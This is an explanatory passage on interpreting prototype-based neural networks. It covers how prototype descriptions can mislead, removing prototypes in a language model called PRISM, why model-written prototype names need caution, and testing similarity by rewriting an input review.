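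A stable description of a prototype can still be misleading. First-person expressions appear in 83.7% of the texts assigned to one human prototype, but they are about as common in other human texts from the same sources, so "the first-person prototype" would be a misleading name for it. Even when a feature is more common in a prototype's texts than in comparable texts, the network may not use that feature to compute similarity.

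Developers can also remove a prototype and see how the output changes. This is especially informative in PRISM, a language model built by Ley and colleagues, because each prototype raises or lowers the scores of tens of thousands of possible next words. If removing one makes "help" and "work" less likely, the developer learns something about its role. In a classifier with two labels, removal only shifts the score toward positive or negative.

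PRISM's prototype names also need some caution. Another language model writes them, mainly from the words each prototype favors and the contexts that activate it. Ley and colleagues intend them only as summaries of surface behavior. If removing a prototype makes its favored words less likely, that doesn't independently confirm its name, because the name was based partly on those words.

Removing a prototype shows how much it matters, but editing the input could show what the network compares. A researcher could rewrite the restaurant review as equally warm praise for a dentist. If its similarity to the "hidden gem" prototype stayed near 0.52, the subject would matter little. If changing the praise to complaints then made the similarity fall sharply, the match would probably depend on sentiment.
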